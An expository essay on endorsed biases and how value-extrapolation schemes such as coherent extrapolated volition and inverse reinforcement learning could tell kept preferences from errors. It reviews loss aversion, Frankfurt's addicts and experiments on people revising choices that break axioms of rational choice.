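# Endorsed biases and refused corrections in the extrapolation of human values

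## What does it mean to approve of one's own bias?

An endorsed bias is a habit of choice or belief that departs from some standard of rationality but that the person wants to keep after thinking it over. For example, a widower may not want anyone to shorten his grief, and an investor who is told that she gives losses too much weight may reply that she wants to decide that way. Here, "bias" means only a systematic departure from a stated standard, while an "error" is a departure that frustrates what the person values. The dispute is usually about whether a given bias is also an error.

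The dispute matters to anyone who wants to build an extrapolation procedure, a method that computes what a person would want under improved conditions or makes people's inconsistent values consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known one, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in 2004. Under CEV, a powerful AI would act on what humanity would wish if it knew more, thought faster and were more like the people it wished to be. Stuart Armstrong's preference synthesis builds a single utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, from a person's weighted preferences. June Ku's proposal looks for values in the brain's decision algorithm. All of these have to keep the values and drop the mistakes, so they need a way to tell the two apart. People's wishes about themselves look like a good guide, except when someone wishes to keep what looks like a mistake.

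### Wanting to want

Most preferences are first-order, meaning they concern things in the world, such as coffee over tea or a safe job over a risky one. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences or ways of deciding, such as wanting to be less jealous. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, mention people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and would rather not have them. An endorsement is instead a meta-preference for keeping a disposition or letting it count.

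The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Two men have the same craving for the same drug, and both will take it. The unwilling addict wants the drug (as Rostbøll remarks, he would not be an addict otherwise), but he hates the craving and wants a different desire to determine what he does. The willing addict wants the craving to determine what he does and is delighted with his condition. Frankfurt added a third figure, the wanton, who craves the drug but has no view about the craving.

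The willing and unwilling addicts look alike from outside. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, argues that neither man controls what he does, and that the difference is whether the act expresses who he is. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that the willing addict is morally responsible for taking the drug because he takes it freely, but that he lacks free will because he would have the craving whatever he thought of it.

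An extrapolation procedure that listened to both men would treat them in opposite ways. Removing the unwilling addict's craving gives him what he wants. The willing addict would fight the same treatment. If a desire to abstain ever got the upper hand in him, according to the teaching notes *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back. Many people will still hesitate to give his approval much weight, since the drug may have produced it. (An endorsement is self-sealing if the disposition it protects causes it and it would lapse without that disposition. Not every endorsement of a bias is like that.)

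### Ana and the coin

Loss aversion is a milder case, and a more useful one, because nobody suspects a drug. It means giving a loss more weight than a gain of equal size, and the coefficient λ (lambda) says how many times more. Take Ana, whose λ is 2.5. Someone offers her the toss of a coin: heads she wins 200, tails she loses 100. In money the toss is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = +50 on average. To Ana it is worth

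0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

so she refuses. She would accept if the prize rose above 250, or if her λ fell below 2. An economist explains to her that this is a bias. Ana says that she follows the arithmetic and wants to stay this way.

The economist Paul Samuelson recalled in *Risk and Uncertainty* that he had offered this bet to colleagues over lunch, with 200 dollars to win and 100 to lose. One of them declined because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain." In lecture slides on behavioral economics, Bushong (2025) models that colleague with the same 2.5 that Ana has.

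Samuelson also considered and dropped a defense of people who turn down bets at two-to-one odds. If each dollar below the exact amount a man now owns mattered much more to him than each dollar above it, his refusal would be no mistake. But Samuelson thought one could give the man a dollar, which would move him above that threshold, and then offer the bet again.

Economists now model loss aversion as a corner in the graph of value, at a reference point that can move as a person's wealth changes. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) measures every outcome x from this point. A gain is worth x^ρ and a loss is worth −λ(−x)^ρ, where the exponent ρ captures a person's ordinary attitude to risk. (Ana's sum above sets ρ to 1.) People are loss averse if λ is above 1 and loss tolerant if it is below 1. If Ana gets a dollar and comes to see her new wealth as the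 starting point, the corner moves to that new level of wealth.

Experimenters usually estimate λ by varying the sums in even-chance gambles until a person is indifferent to playing, a method that *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* describes. How unusual Ana is depends on which estimates one accepts. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. Someone with exactly that λ would only just take Ana's bet, valuing it at about +2. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites lower figures, including a mean of 1.31 from a meta-analysis of 17 studies and, from a re-analysis of the data behind the 1.955, an estimate of only 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering.

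Chapman and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that about half were loss tolerant. In one sample of 1,000 people, 60% chose a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12 over no bet. Only 28% of a student sample did. Loss aversion was also more common among people with high cognitive ability. So not all humans share Ana's loss aversion, and her refusal is hard to attribute to poor arithmetic.

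### What her choices cannot show

No amount of observing Ana can settle whether her 2.5 is part of what she values or a fault in how she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does.

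Two unknowns describe a person. The reward function R scores each action in each situation and represents the person's values. The planner p turns values into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), a complete record of what the person would do in every situation. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that ignores R and always outputs π.

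Applied to Ana, the theorem allows accounts like these:

| What Ana values | How she decides | Is her refusal a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Money, with gains and losses counting equally | She inflates losses 2.5 times | Yes |
| Money, with losses counting 2.5 times as much | Flawlessly | No |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed routine that ignores values | No, since she has nothing to lose |
| Doing whatever she in fact does | Flawlessly | No |
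| Not doing whatever she in fact does | She always picks what she values least | Yes, like everything else she does |

Every row predicts the refusal, and someone could extend each one to predict everything else Ana will ever do. More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly. If an AI guesses which row is right and acts on it, then whatever it does, its regret (the value it forgoes) is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

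Economists know a version of this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial way to fit observed behavior perfectly, which is to define the reward for each action as the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. The paper also suggests that experiments on how people's behavior changes in new environments might help. Such experiments do narrow down the possible rewards for someone who has already assumed how rational the subject is, but in Ana's case that assumption is what is in dispute.

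Knowing the type of irrationality may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents that discount the future more as humans do, with impatience sharpest over short delays. They found that, in general, such an agent's behavior does not reveal enough about its rewards to identify the policy that would serve it best. This hardly matters for a program that only has to imitate someone, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it matters a great deal when the purpose is to understand what the person really wants.

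The natural reply is Occam's razor. Surely the account on which Ana values nothing is sillier than the others, and a preference for simple explanations would weed it out? Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it would not. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce Ana's behavior, and the last three rows of the table contain hardly anything else, so they sit close to the minimum. A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. (Why does an irrelevant number shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine?)

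That last step is a conjecture they argue for informally, and the claim about the silly accounts assumes a "reasonable" programming language. But the razor fails even without the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of both the values and the planner in the sensible account, whatever it is, the result predicts the same behavior and is about equally simple, but it has Ana wanting the opposite of everything she wants.

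People nevertheless interpret each other's wishes constantly, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation could have supplied these beliefs. They call them normative assumptions. An extrapolation procedure also needs some normative assumptions.

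The person's own verdict is an attractive candidate because it bears directly on the question that choices leave open. With it, a designer can tell the two addicts apart without deciding what is good for somebody else. CEV relies on such verdicts when it refers to the people we wish we were, and in Armstrong's synthesis, meta-preferences can raise or lower the weight of the preferences they concern.

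### What Ana might mean

Ana concludes that she wants to stay this way. This is a self-protective endorsement, in which a person approves of an apparent error or forbids its correction. Her statement could express at least three different wishes.

Ana may simply approve of her loss aversion and want to keep it. Perhaps she thinks that people who mind losing things take better care of them. This is an opinion about loss aversion, and it is open to argument. She could hold it today and still welcome a correction once somebody showed her the harm the habit does over a lifetime.

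Ana may be forbidding others to correct her bias. She can do that without approving of it, just as a man can dislike his own jealousy and still want nobody else to tamper with it. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preferences" for wishes about how one's preferences come about, and they hold that a bad process can spoil a change even when the person would be content with the outcome. Ana need not go as far as Frankfurt's willing addict, who approves of his craving and would act to restore it if he lost it.

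Or Ana may be rejecting any computed answer, as in "no machine will tell me what I want." Her objection is then not about loss aversion, since she would say the same to a procedure that reported her λ of 2.5 as one of her true values. This makes her wish hard to satisfy. Changing the answer would not help, but giving her a part in the calculation might, if she minds having the answer imposed on her.

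### The dilemma

If a person's own judgment defines what counts as an error, Ana makes none, because she has heard and understood the claim that she is biased and has rejected it. A procedure that removes only what she regards as mistakes will therefore leave her λ at 2.5 and keep refusing bets worth 50 on average. Many people would accept that result for Ana, but the same rule implies that the willing addict makes no mistake either, and that nobody can be wrong about which of their habits are mistakes.

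Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality, because those assessments change with things as trivial as the order of the questions and people fail to notice some of their own biases.

If Ana's judgment does not define error, some other standard must, and it needs a justification that does not rest on her say-so. Average winnings could be that standard, but she already knows about it and does not accept it. Philosophers and economists more often appeal to what a person would want with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues answer that these conditions are also meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, and requiring calm reflection overrides their view before the procedure computes anything.

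A compromise would treat the endorsement as one consideration among several. Franklin and colleagues lean toward this view, saying that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. This helps with people whose wishes conflict, like the unwilling addict, but much less with Ana. She is reluctant to lose and approves of that reluctance, so she has no conflicting preference to weigh against them, except perhaps a general wish to be rational, if she has one.

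## Do people stand by choices that break the rules of rational choice?

Ana kept her loss aversion after an economist explained the case against it. Researchers have staged similar conversations in the laboratory since the 1960s. They show people that their choices break an axiom, a rule that theorists expect a rational person's choices to obey, and let them reconsider. One such axiom, transitivity, requires that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also choose A over C. A person who obeys a short list of these axioms fits expected utility theory. She chooses as if she gave every outcome a score and took the option with the highest average score.

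People readily reverse some choices that break the rules of rational choice, but stand by others. Researchers disagree about how many of those others people really endorse, and much of the disagreement comes from how they design their studies and count the results.

### Savage changes his mind

Independence is the most disputed axiom. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people to choose between a sure $10 and an 80% chance of $13.50, and separately between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. Under independence the cut should make no difference, so anyone who takes the sure $10 should also take the 25% chance of $10. A familiar pattern is to take the sure $10 in the first pair but the 20% chance of $13.50 in the second.

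The French economist Maurice Allais devised problems of this kind in the early 1950s and tried them on Leonard Savage, an American statistician whose own theory included the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Savage's answers broke his own principle, but after thinking it over he reversed one of them and wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error." Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. According to Mongin (2019), he also hinted that experiments could help to define rationality, and a few papers in the 1970s took up this idea by asking subjects for their reasons.

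MacCrimmon (1968) talked subjects through their violations of the rules and let them change their answers. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) write that this early work found evidence that people want to correct intransitive choices, but that it had small samples, weak incentives and loosely structured discussions. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 subjects written arguments about the hypothetical choices they had just made, and few changed their minds.

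### Choosing the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted any disagreement to be between a subject's own judgments, not between the subject and an experimenter. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first judged rules in the abstract. Each rule appeared as a diagram in which colored circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30. Subjects decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. If the dice picked that decision for payment, a subject who had chosen the rule got whichever lottery the rule selected.

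Subjects saw six standard axioms mixed with six "control axioms" that prescribed the opposite. Under the control version of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C receives C instead of A. Subjects chose the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 10% of the time, so they were not simply agreeing to every axiom they were shown.

The second stage consisted of 33 lottery questions, many of them designed to provoke violations. Choosing a rule did not help people follow it. Subjects broke the axioms they had chosen 30% of the time and the ones they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters for inferring a person's values from her meta-preferences, because what people say about a principle can be unrelated to whether they follow it in a particular case.

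Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding what the axiom implies. In the third stage, subjects saw each conflict on one screen, with the axiom they had chosen next to the lottery choices that broke it. They could change their lottery choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing. Across 468 conflicts, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom 47% of the time, dropped the axiom 13% of the time and left the conflict standing 37% of the time. With control axioms, they dropped the axiom in 35% of conflicts and changed their lottery choices to fit it in 20%.

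Results differ greatly between axioms, which the averages do not show. In this table, the first percentage is a share of subjects and the others are shares of conflicts. A few subjects made some other change.

| Axiom | What it requires | Chose the rule | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same question gets the same answer | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
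| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding an option does not change the choice between the others | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Choices do not run in a circle | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Swapping a part that both lotteries share does not change the choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with a third, in equal measure, does not change the choice | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
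| First-order stochastic dominance | If one lottery is never less likely to pay at least a given sum, and sometimes likelier, take it | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Hardly anybody defends the violations near the top of the table. One question offered a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $10. Another added a 20% chance of $7, which is plainly worse than a 20% chance of $10. Adding this decoy still shifted some people's choice between the original two. Of the 18 subjects who had chosen the relevant axiom and broke it here, 15 changed their lottery choices and none dropped the axiom, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix. Nearly half of subjects (46%) were also willing to give up $1 to revisit their choices under at least one axiom.

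The conflicts that people left unchanged are harder to interpret, and tiredness probably explains some of them. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost $1, subjects left 33% of conflicts unchanged at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

### Second thoughts about retirement

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) got a stronger result by using simpler rules. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, they asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They split the independence axiom into six rules that an untrained person could follow, and added transitivity. They then asked students whether it made sense to have chosen differently in two questions that the axioms treat as the same. About half the time, as a placebo, they asked about choices that already agreed. Students who attended both sessions revised 46.0% of the inconsistent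 choices and 1.9% of the consistent ones.

These 237 students returned after two to four weeks. By the end, their inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and their circles from 38.1% to 5.3%. Reflection seems to have made their choices more coherent without systematically changing their average willingness to take risks, although the estimates of that willingness are noisy.

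One of the rules did not gain any ground at all. It forbids letting a "background counterfactual" influence a choice, and Benjamin and colleagues relate it to judging outcomes against a reference point that never came about. This is as close as these experiments come to Ana, since loss aversion also depends on a reference point. (The lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study paid zero or more, so nobody in it stood to lose anything.)

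### An argument for each side

People respond differently when someone else makes the case for an axiom. Bayle and colleagues cite two studies by Humphrey and Kruse (2024, 2025) in which people kept breaking independence after reading Savage's argument for it. The first study repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with real money and 147 subjects. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read an argument for it, those who had respected it read Allais' argument for breaking it, and then everyone chose again.

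The share of subjects who violated Savage's principle was about 41% both before and after the arguments, because 32 people switched to following it and 33 switched to violating it. But the kind of violation changed. Before the arguments, violations were split about equally between the direction Allais defended and the opposite direction, for which no one has a good argument. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were in the direction Allais defended. People seem to have kept or adopted the violations they could find a reason for and dropped the others.

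This counts against the view that violations of independence are mostly slips. It also counts a little against Allais, since around a third of the people who read his argument switched to the choices he defended, and they might not have switched if they had read something else.

### A worse lottery with less regret

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, chose lotteries for which a person could have a reason to break the rules. The reason is regret. In this pair, each column is an event with the probability shown, and the same draw determines what both lotteries pay:

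| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The average payoffs are

L1: 0.20 × 30 + 0.42 × 9 = €9.78

L2: 0.18 × 9 + 0.20 × 9 + 0.20 × 30 = €9.42.

L1 also dominates L2. Both have a 20% chance of paying €30, but L1 pays at least €9 with probability 62% and L2 with probability only 58%. On the usual view, nobody should choose L2. Yet if the last column comes up, a person who chose L1 gets nothing and knows that she would have had €30 with L2. Someone who chose L2 can miss out on at most €21, which happens when she receives €9 and L1 would have paid €30.

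Regret can justify choosing L2 only if large regrets hurt disproportionately more than small ones. If regret equals the money missed, L1 is still better, with an average regret of 0.18 × 9 + 0.20 × 30 = 7.62, compared with 0.20 × 21 + 0.42 × 9 = 7.98 for L2. If regret grows with the square of the money missed, the averages are about 195 for L1 and 122 for L2. A person who feels regret in this second way, and cares enough about avoiding it, has a reason to give up 36 cents on average. When earlier researchers offered 90 subjects the same pair with smaller prizes, 42% chose L2.

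Herweg and colleagues tested four of the axioms on 237 subjects in Bonn: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They kept the three stages but let all subjects revise any of their choices, including those who had declined an axiom and those whose choices already satisfied it. They counted a violation as a mistake if the subject finally chose the axiom and revised the lottery choices to follow it, and as intentional if the subject finally declined the axiom and kept violating it.

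On this scoring, about 70% of the clearly interpretable violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. More than half of the 237 subjects fitted no single description across all four axioms. Of the rest, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke them by mistake and 52% broke at least one on purpose. That last group was about 23% of all subjects.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the gap comes from whom the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to subjects who had chosen an axiom and then broken it. Their figures therefore leave out people who declined an axiom, broke it and were content, although these people look like the clearest deliberate violators. When Herweg and colleagues excluded everyone who had initially declined an axiom, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

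The wider count also has a weakness, because a subject who declined an axiom, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without reading would count as an intentional violator. The earlier study would have counted someone equally inattentive as leaving a conflict unresolved. Herweg and colleagues' percentages imply 167 intentional violations and 73 mistakes, counting each subject's conduct toward each axiom separately. Only 49 of the 167 violations involved a subject who had first chosen the axiom and then dropped it. In another 71 cases, the subject had chosen the axiom and corrected the lottery choices to match. So when people actively settled a conflict with a rule they had chosen, they sided with the rule 59% of the time, compared with 79% in the Ohio study. Some gap is unsurprising because the two studies used different axioms and lotteries, and it is considerably smaller than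 the headline figures suggest.

The control axioms show that subjects were not agreeing to everything, but critics also suspect that these absurd rules made the sensible ones next to them look better. Without controls, subjects in Bonn chose the axioms only 61% of the time on average, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues also redrew most of the diagrams and renamed the rules "choice assistants" (they worried that German students might feel obliged to follow a rule). Transitivity is the fairest comparison because its diagram was the same in both studies, and subjects chose it 68% of the time in Bonn and 83% in Ohio.

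The layout of the lotteries matters most for dominance. Nielsen and Rehbeck listed each lottery's prizes in order, with nothing to indicate which prizes would have occurred together. One of their questions was:

| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest prize | $2 (10%) | $2 (5%) |
| Middle prize | $16 (5%) | $3 (5%) |
| Top prize | $19 (85%) | $19 (90%) |

B dominates A, but people look along the middle row, see $16 for A against $3 for B, and prefer A. Herweg and colleagues compare such questions to optical illusions and argue that the questions are designed to produce mistakes. When they showed L1 and L2 to 112 new subjects in this layout, none chose L2.

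That result has two explanations. First, the list removes the reason for choosing L2, since a reader can no longer see that L1 might pay nothing just when L2 would pay €30. Second, it puts a 38% chance of nothing beside a 42% chance of nothing, which makes the dominance obvious. If the second explanation is the main one, some of the people who chose L2 in the original layout had not noticed that it was worse. The revisions suggest that both explanations play a part, because about half of the dominance violations in Bonn were intentional and half were mistakes. The new layout made little difference for the other three axioms, and most violations of those still counted as intentional.

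Bayle and colleagues suspect that some axioms are too complicated. They reanalyzed the Ohio data, testing each axiom separately and allowing for similarity among one person's answers. They checked whether subjects changed their lotteries to fit an axiom more often than to fit its control. Only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives passed. The axioms that failed include dominance, independence and branch independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck had explained all three using mixtures of lotteries, which most people find hard to think about.

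Consistency also failed, although it is perhaps the simplest axiom and subjects corrected 79% of their violations of it. Only 5% of subjects had chosen its control, so there was almost no data for comparison, and the failure is weak evidence that people do not care about being consistent.

The same team then recruited 451 Americans online to test independence of irrelevant alternatives alone. The main finding held up, but the percentages were smaller. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its control. Of these participants, 51% chose the control, a rule that reverses their own preferences, so it is hard to treat every choice of a rule as a considered endorsement.

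### Endorsement or misunderstanding?

A person may stand by a choice because she approves of it or because she has not understood what is wrong with it, and the record of revisions looks much the same either way. Of the 55 subjects who had chosen the dominance axiom and then picked Lottery A, which violates it, 18 switched to fit the axiom, 12 dropped the axiom and 25 changed nothing. Two thirds therefore kept Lottery A, even though they had seen the conflict on screen with a written explanation. It is hard to think of a reason to want A, so misunderstanding or fatigue is the likely cause.

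Among the subjects who had chosen independence and broke it on the pair of questions with a sure $10, 11 changed their lotteries to fit, 4 dropped the axiom and 21 did nothing (one made a change that did not help). The pattern is similar, but here a person could have a good reason for breaking the axiom, because she may value certainty. The revisions alone don't show which subjects had that reason in mind. Bayle and colleagues describe violations of independence in one place as a rejection of the axiom and in another as errors that people fail to recognize.

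Unlike most of these subjects, Ana can repeat the economist's argument before rejecting it. An extrapolation procedure would need at least that much from a person before treating her persistence as an endorsement. It would also help to know her reasons. The experimenters of the 1970s sought such reasons, and Mongin recommends that decision theorists start collecting them again.

An online study of the independence axiom by Nielsen and Rehbeck gives no support to the idea that better reasoning would lead everyone to accept the axiom. Its 500 participants also took a test of whether they could resist tempting wrong answers. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their lotteries to fit the axiom and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their lotteries and 30% dropped the axiom. These are correlations from a noisy sample, in which people treated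 independence and its opposite much alike.

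## Which biases do people say they want to keep?

Many people say they want to keep a bias when it concerns their friends, their marriages or their own characters. They care more about these than about the axioms of choice, on which few have strong feelings. People approve of thinking better of a friend or spouse than the evidence warrants, they recommend optimism, and they show little interest in altering traits such as kindness. But they want accuracy, or even caution, when someone must estimate the odds of success, and they seldom defend a belief just because it makes life easier. It is less clear how firm these wishes are, since changing the wording of a question can reverse some of the answers.

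### Believing in a friend

Adam learns that campus police have found cocaine in the room of his childhood friend John. John says it isn't his and asks Adam to trust him. Adam then hears that John has no roommate and that people have seen him with drug dealers. What should Adam believe?

In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) gave each of 839 American adults one of six stories, including this one. Readers of this story first estimated how likely John's innocence would look to a perfectly detached artificial intelligence with all of Adam's evidence. They then gave the highest and lowest probabilities that the evidence allowed, and finally said what Adam ought to believe. The first two figures in the table are the average probabilities that participants gave to the kinder or more hopeful belief. The last column gives the share of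 participants who recommended more confidence in that belief than they had said the evidence allowed.

| The hopeful belief | Most accurate | Ought to believe | Went beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newlywed's marriage will last, though 70% of similar ones end in divorce | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| A woman's husband will survive a cancer that only 15% of patients survive for a year | 24% | 36% | 23% |
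| An approaching Black man is not dangerous, despite statistics about local gangs | 30% | 39% | 14% |
| A new pupil who bullied others on his first day will behave well tomorrow | 17% | 25% | 13% |
| John is innocent | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| An approaching woman is a surgeon, though 90% of the surgeons there are men | 30% | 31% | 8% |

Overall, 53% of participants said that the character should be more hopeful than their own most accurate estimate, though the story about the surgeon produced no reliable gap between the two. The gap doesn't depend on a belief helping to make itself true. A husband's faith might help his marriage, but the gap also appeared in the story about Adam, whose beliefs can't change who owned the cocaine.

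Most of the people who recommended extra hope stayed within the range they thought the evidence allowed. They were giving John the benefit of the doubt, and might stop if they came to think the evidence left no doubt. The 17% who went outside the range had already granted that the evidence was against the belief, so hearing this again would probably not change their minds. Participants also let the human characters stretch the evidence a little further than the machine could, to 54% on average instead of 50%, but only in the hopeful direction.

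Adam's closeness to John seems to matter. In a second study, with 1,021 adults and four of the stories, Cusimano and Lombrozo added a character who had the same information but a weaker tie. For example, Jasmine grew up with Adam and John but has drifted away from both. When both characters chose the hopeful belief, participants rated the close friend or relative as more justified than the distant one (5.02 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). When both followed the evidence, participants rated the close one as slightly less justified (5.04 against 5.30).

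A third study addressed the possibility that participants suspected the close friend of knowing something he had not passed on. It excluded everyone who thought the evidence differed, which left 142 of 233 people. Those remaining put the chance that Brian, a newlywed, would divorce at a little under 60%. They still rated him as more justified in believing the chance was zero (5.24) than in believing it was 70% (4.05). For Brian's friend Patrick, the two ratings were almost the same.

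These judgments favor partiality, the extra weight people give to someone because of their relationship to that person, but they have two limits. The distant characters wanted to be hopeful only because they disliked the alternative (Jasmine hates to think of anyone getting involved in drugs), so the comparison varies the characters' reasons as well as their closeness. The judgments are also only about what to believe, so someone can approve of Brian's faith in his marriage and still object to a manager who hires his cousin.

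### Admitting it in oneself

Someone can recommend a bias to Adam without wanting one themselves. Until recently, most psychologists would have doubted that people could knowingly approve of bias in their own beliefs. Many experiments had found that people think they are less biased than others, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. The usual explanation was that people try to be objective and correct any bias they notice, so the only biases left are the ones they cannot see. On that account, someone who admitted to a biased belief would already be starting to give it up.

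In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) argue that moral reasons are an exception. They count a belief as biased if something unrelated to its accuracy, such as the good it does, helped to produce it.

They first asked 347 people about their own beliefs on matters such as God, free will and genetically modified food. People believed a claim 90% of the time when they thought their evidence favored it, and 17% of the time when they thought it did not. But for the fifth of claims that people considered morally best to believe, they believed 43% of the time even when they thought their evidence did not favor the claim, and those believers felt fairly justified (4.92 out of 7). Some of them thought the evidence was evenly balanced, so not all were believing against it. Practical benefits, such as an easier life, made no difference once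 the analysis accounted for moral ones.

People could be wrong about what shapes their beliefs, so the next studies produced a bias and checked whether people noticed it. Each of 1,070 participants read about one of two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. The two tipping studies used similar methods, but one found that white customers left larger tips than minority customers and the other found no difference. Some participants read only about the aims and methods, while others also read the results.

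Learning the results slightly lowered the rated quality of the study that found a racial difference, from 3.84 to 3.49 out of 7, but hardly changed the rating of the other study. Prior knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because people in a pilot study had on average guessed that there was a difference, with little confidence either way. Participants who learned of the racial difference also said their views on respect had influenced them more than those who knew only the methods did (4.24 against 3.59), so they had at least partly noticed the bias.

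Across all groups, 74% said these views had influenced them the right amount. That figure overstates how many people approve of their bias, since it includes people who reported no influence and were happy about it. The group that admitted to more influence was no less satisfied with it, which is better evidence of approval.

In a further study of 700 people, 70% accepted the finding of no racial difference and only 53% accepted the finding of a difference. Those who accepted the difference showed the usual blind spot, rating others as more swayed by respect than they were themselves (4.70 against 3.60). Those who rejected it gave themselves and others almost the same rating, about 4.5. For wishful thinking, participants as a whole still saw more bias in others than in themselves.

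The last study dealt with a subject on which people have opposing moral worries. Cusimano and Lombrozo gave 800 people one of two results from a Dutch study of puberty suppressants for adolescents with gender dysphoria. Some were told that the patients' psychological functioning had improved, and others that their dysphoria had not. People who worried most about young patients regretting treatment were slower to accept that functioning had improved and quicker to accept that dysphoria had not. The pattern was reversed among people who worried most about patients missing out on treatment. Both groups tended to cite the worry that matched their conclusion, and more than three quarters of participants said they had given each worry the right weight. Cusimano and Lombrozo replicated the main results of the last two studies in new samples of 500, 600 and 1,000 people.

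They conclude only that people sometimes see and approve of their moral biases, and take no position on whether these are errors. It can be reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before accepting a claim if wrongly accepting it would do great harm. But the blind spot no longer justifies a general assumption that people would want their biases removed if they could see them.

### Hope and the word "optimistic"

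In *Prescribed Optimism*, Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) asked whether people want to predict their futures accurately. Their 383 participants read about someone facing an investment, an application for an academic award, an operation or a dinner party. A third said what kind of prediction would be best, on a scale from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). The others said what the character would predict, or what they themselves would predict.

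The average recommendation was +1.12, almost one standard deviation from accuracy (d = 0.93). Participants recommended "moderately optimistic" predictions nearly twice as often as "accurate" ones. They expected both the characters and themselves to make predictions of only +0.82, so they apparently knew about the bias and wanted a little more of it.

People recommended more optimism in some situations than in others. Recommendations averaged +0.33 when the decision had not yet been made, it belonged to someone else, and the character had little control over the result. They averaged +1.91 when the character had already chosen and could still affect the outcome. Tenney, Logg and Moore, in *Too optimistic about optimism*, likewise found that people recommend more optimism for carrying out a decision than for making one. This makes sense, because an overly optimistic forecast can keep someone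 working on a plan but can also lead them to choose a bad one.

Two other teams repeated the study by Armor and colleagues and got the same result. But "optimistic" can describe a person's mood or her estimate of the odds, and Miller et al. (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, suspected that participants meant mood. They gave three of the situations to 331 students at the University of Iowa. Half answered the original question, and the others said whether the character should underestimate, accurately estimate or overestimate the likelihood of success.

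With the original wording, 53% of answers favored optimism, but with the new wording only 20% favored overestimating, and the average answer was slightly below accurate. In a later study that asked about both feelings and estimates, 151 of 208 students wanted the character in at least one of the stories to feel optimistic while estimating the odds accurately or too low.

Most of this approval of optimism therefore seems to be for an attitude. A patient can be hopeful going into an operation while knowing that it fails four times in ten. If that is what people want, an extrapolation procedure could correct a person's estimate of her odds without taking away her hope.

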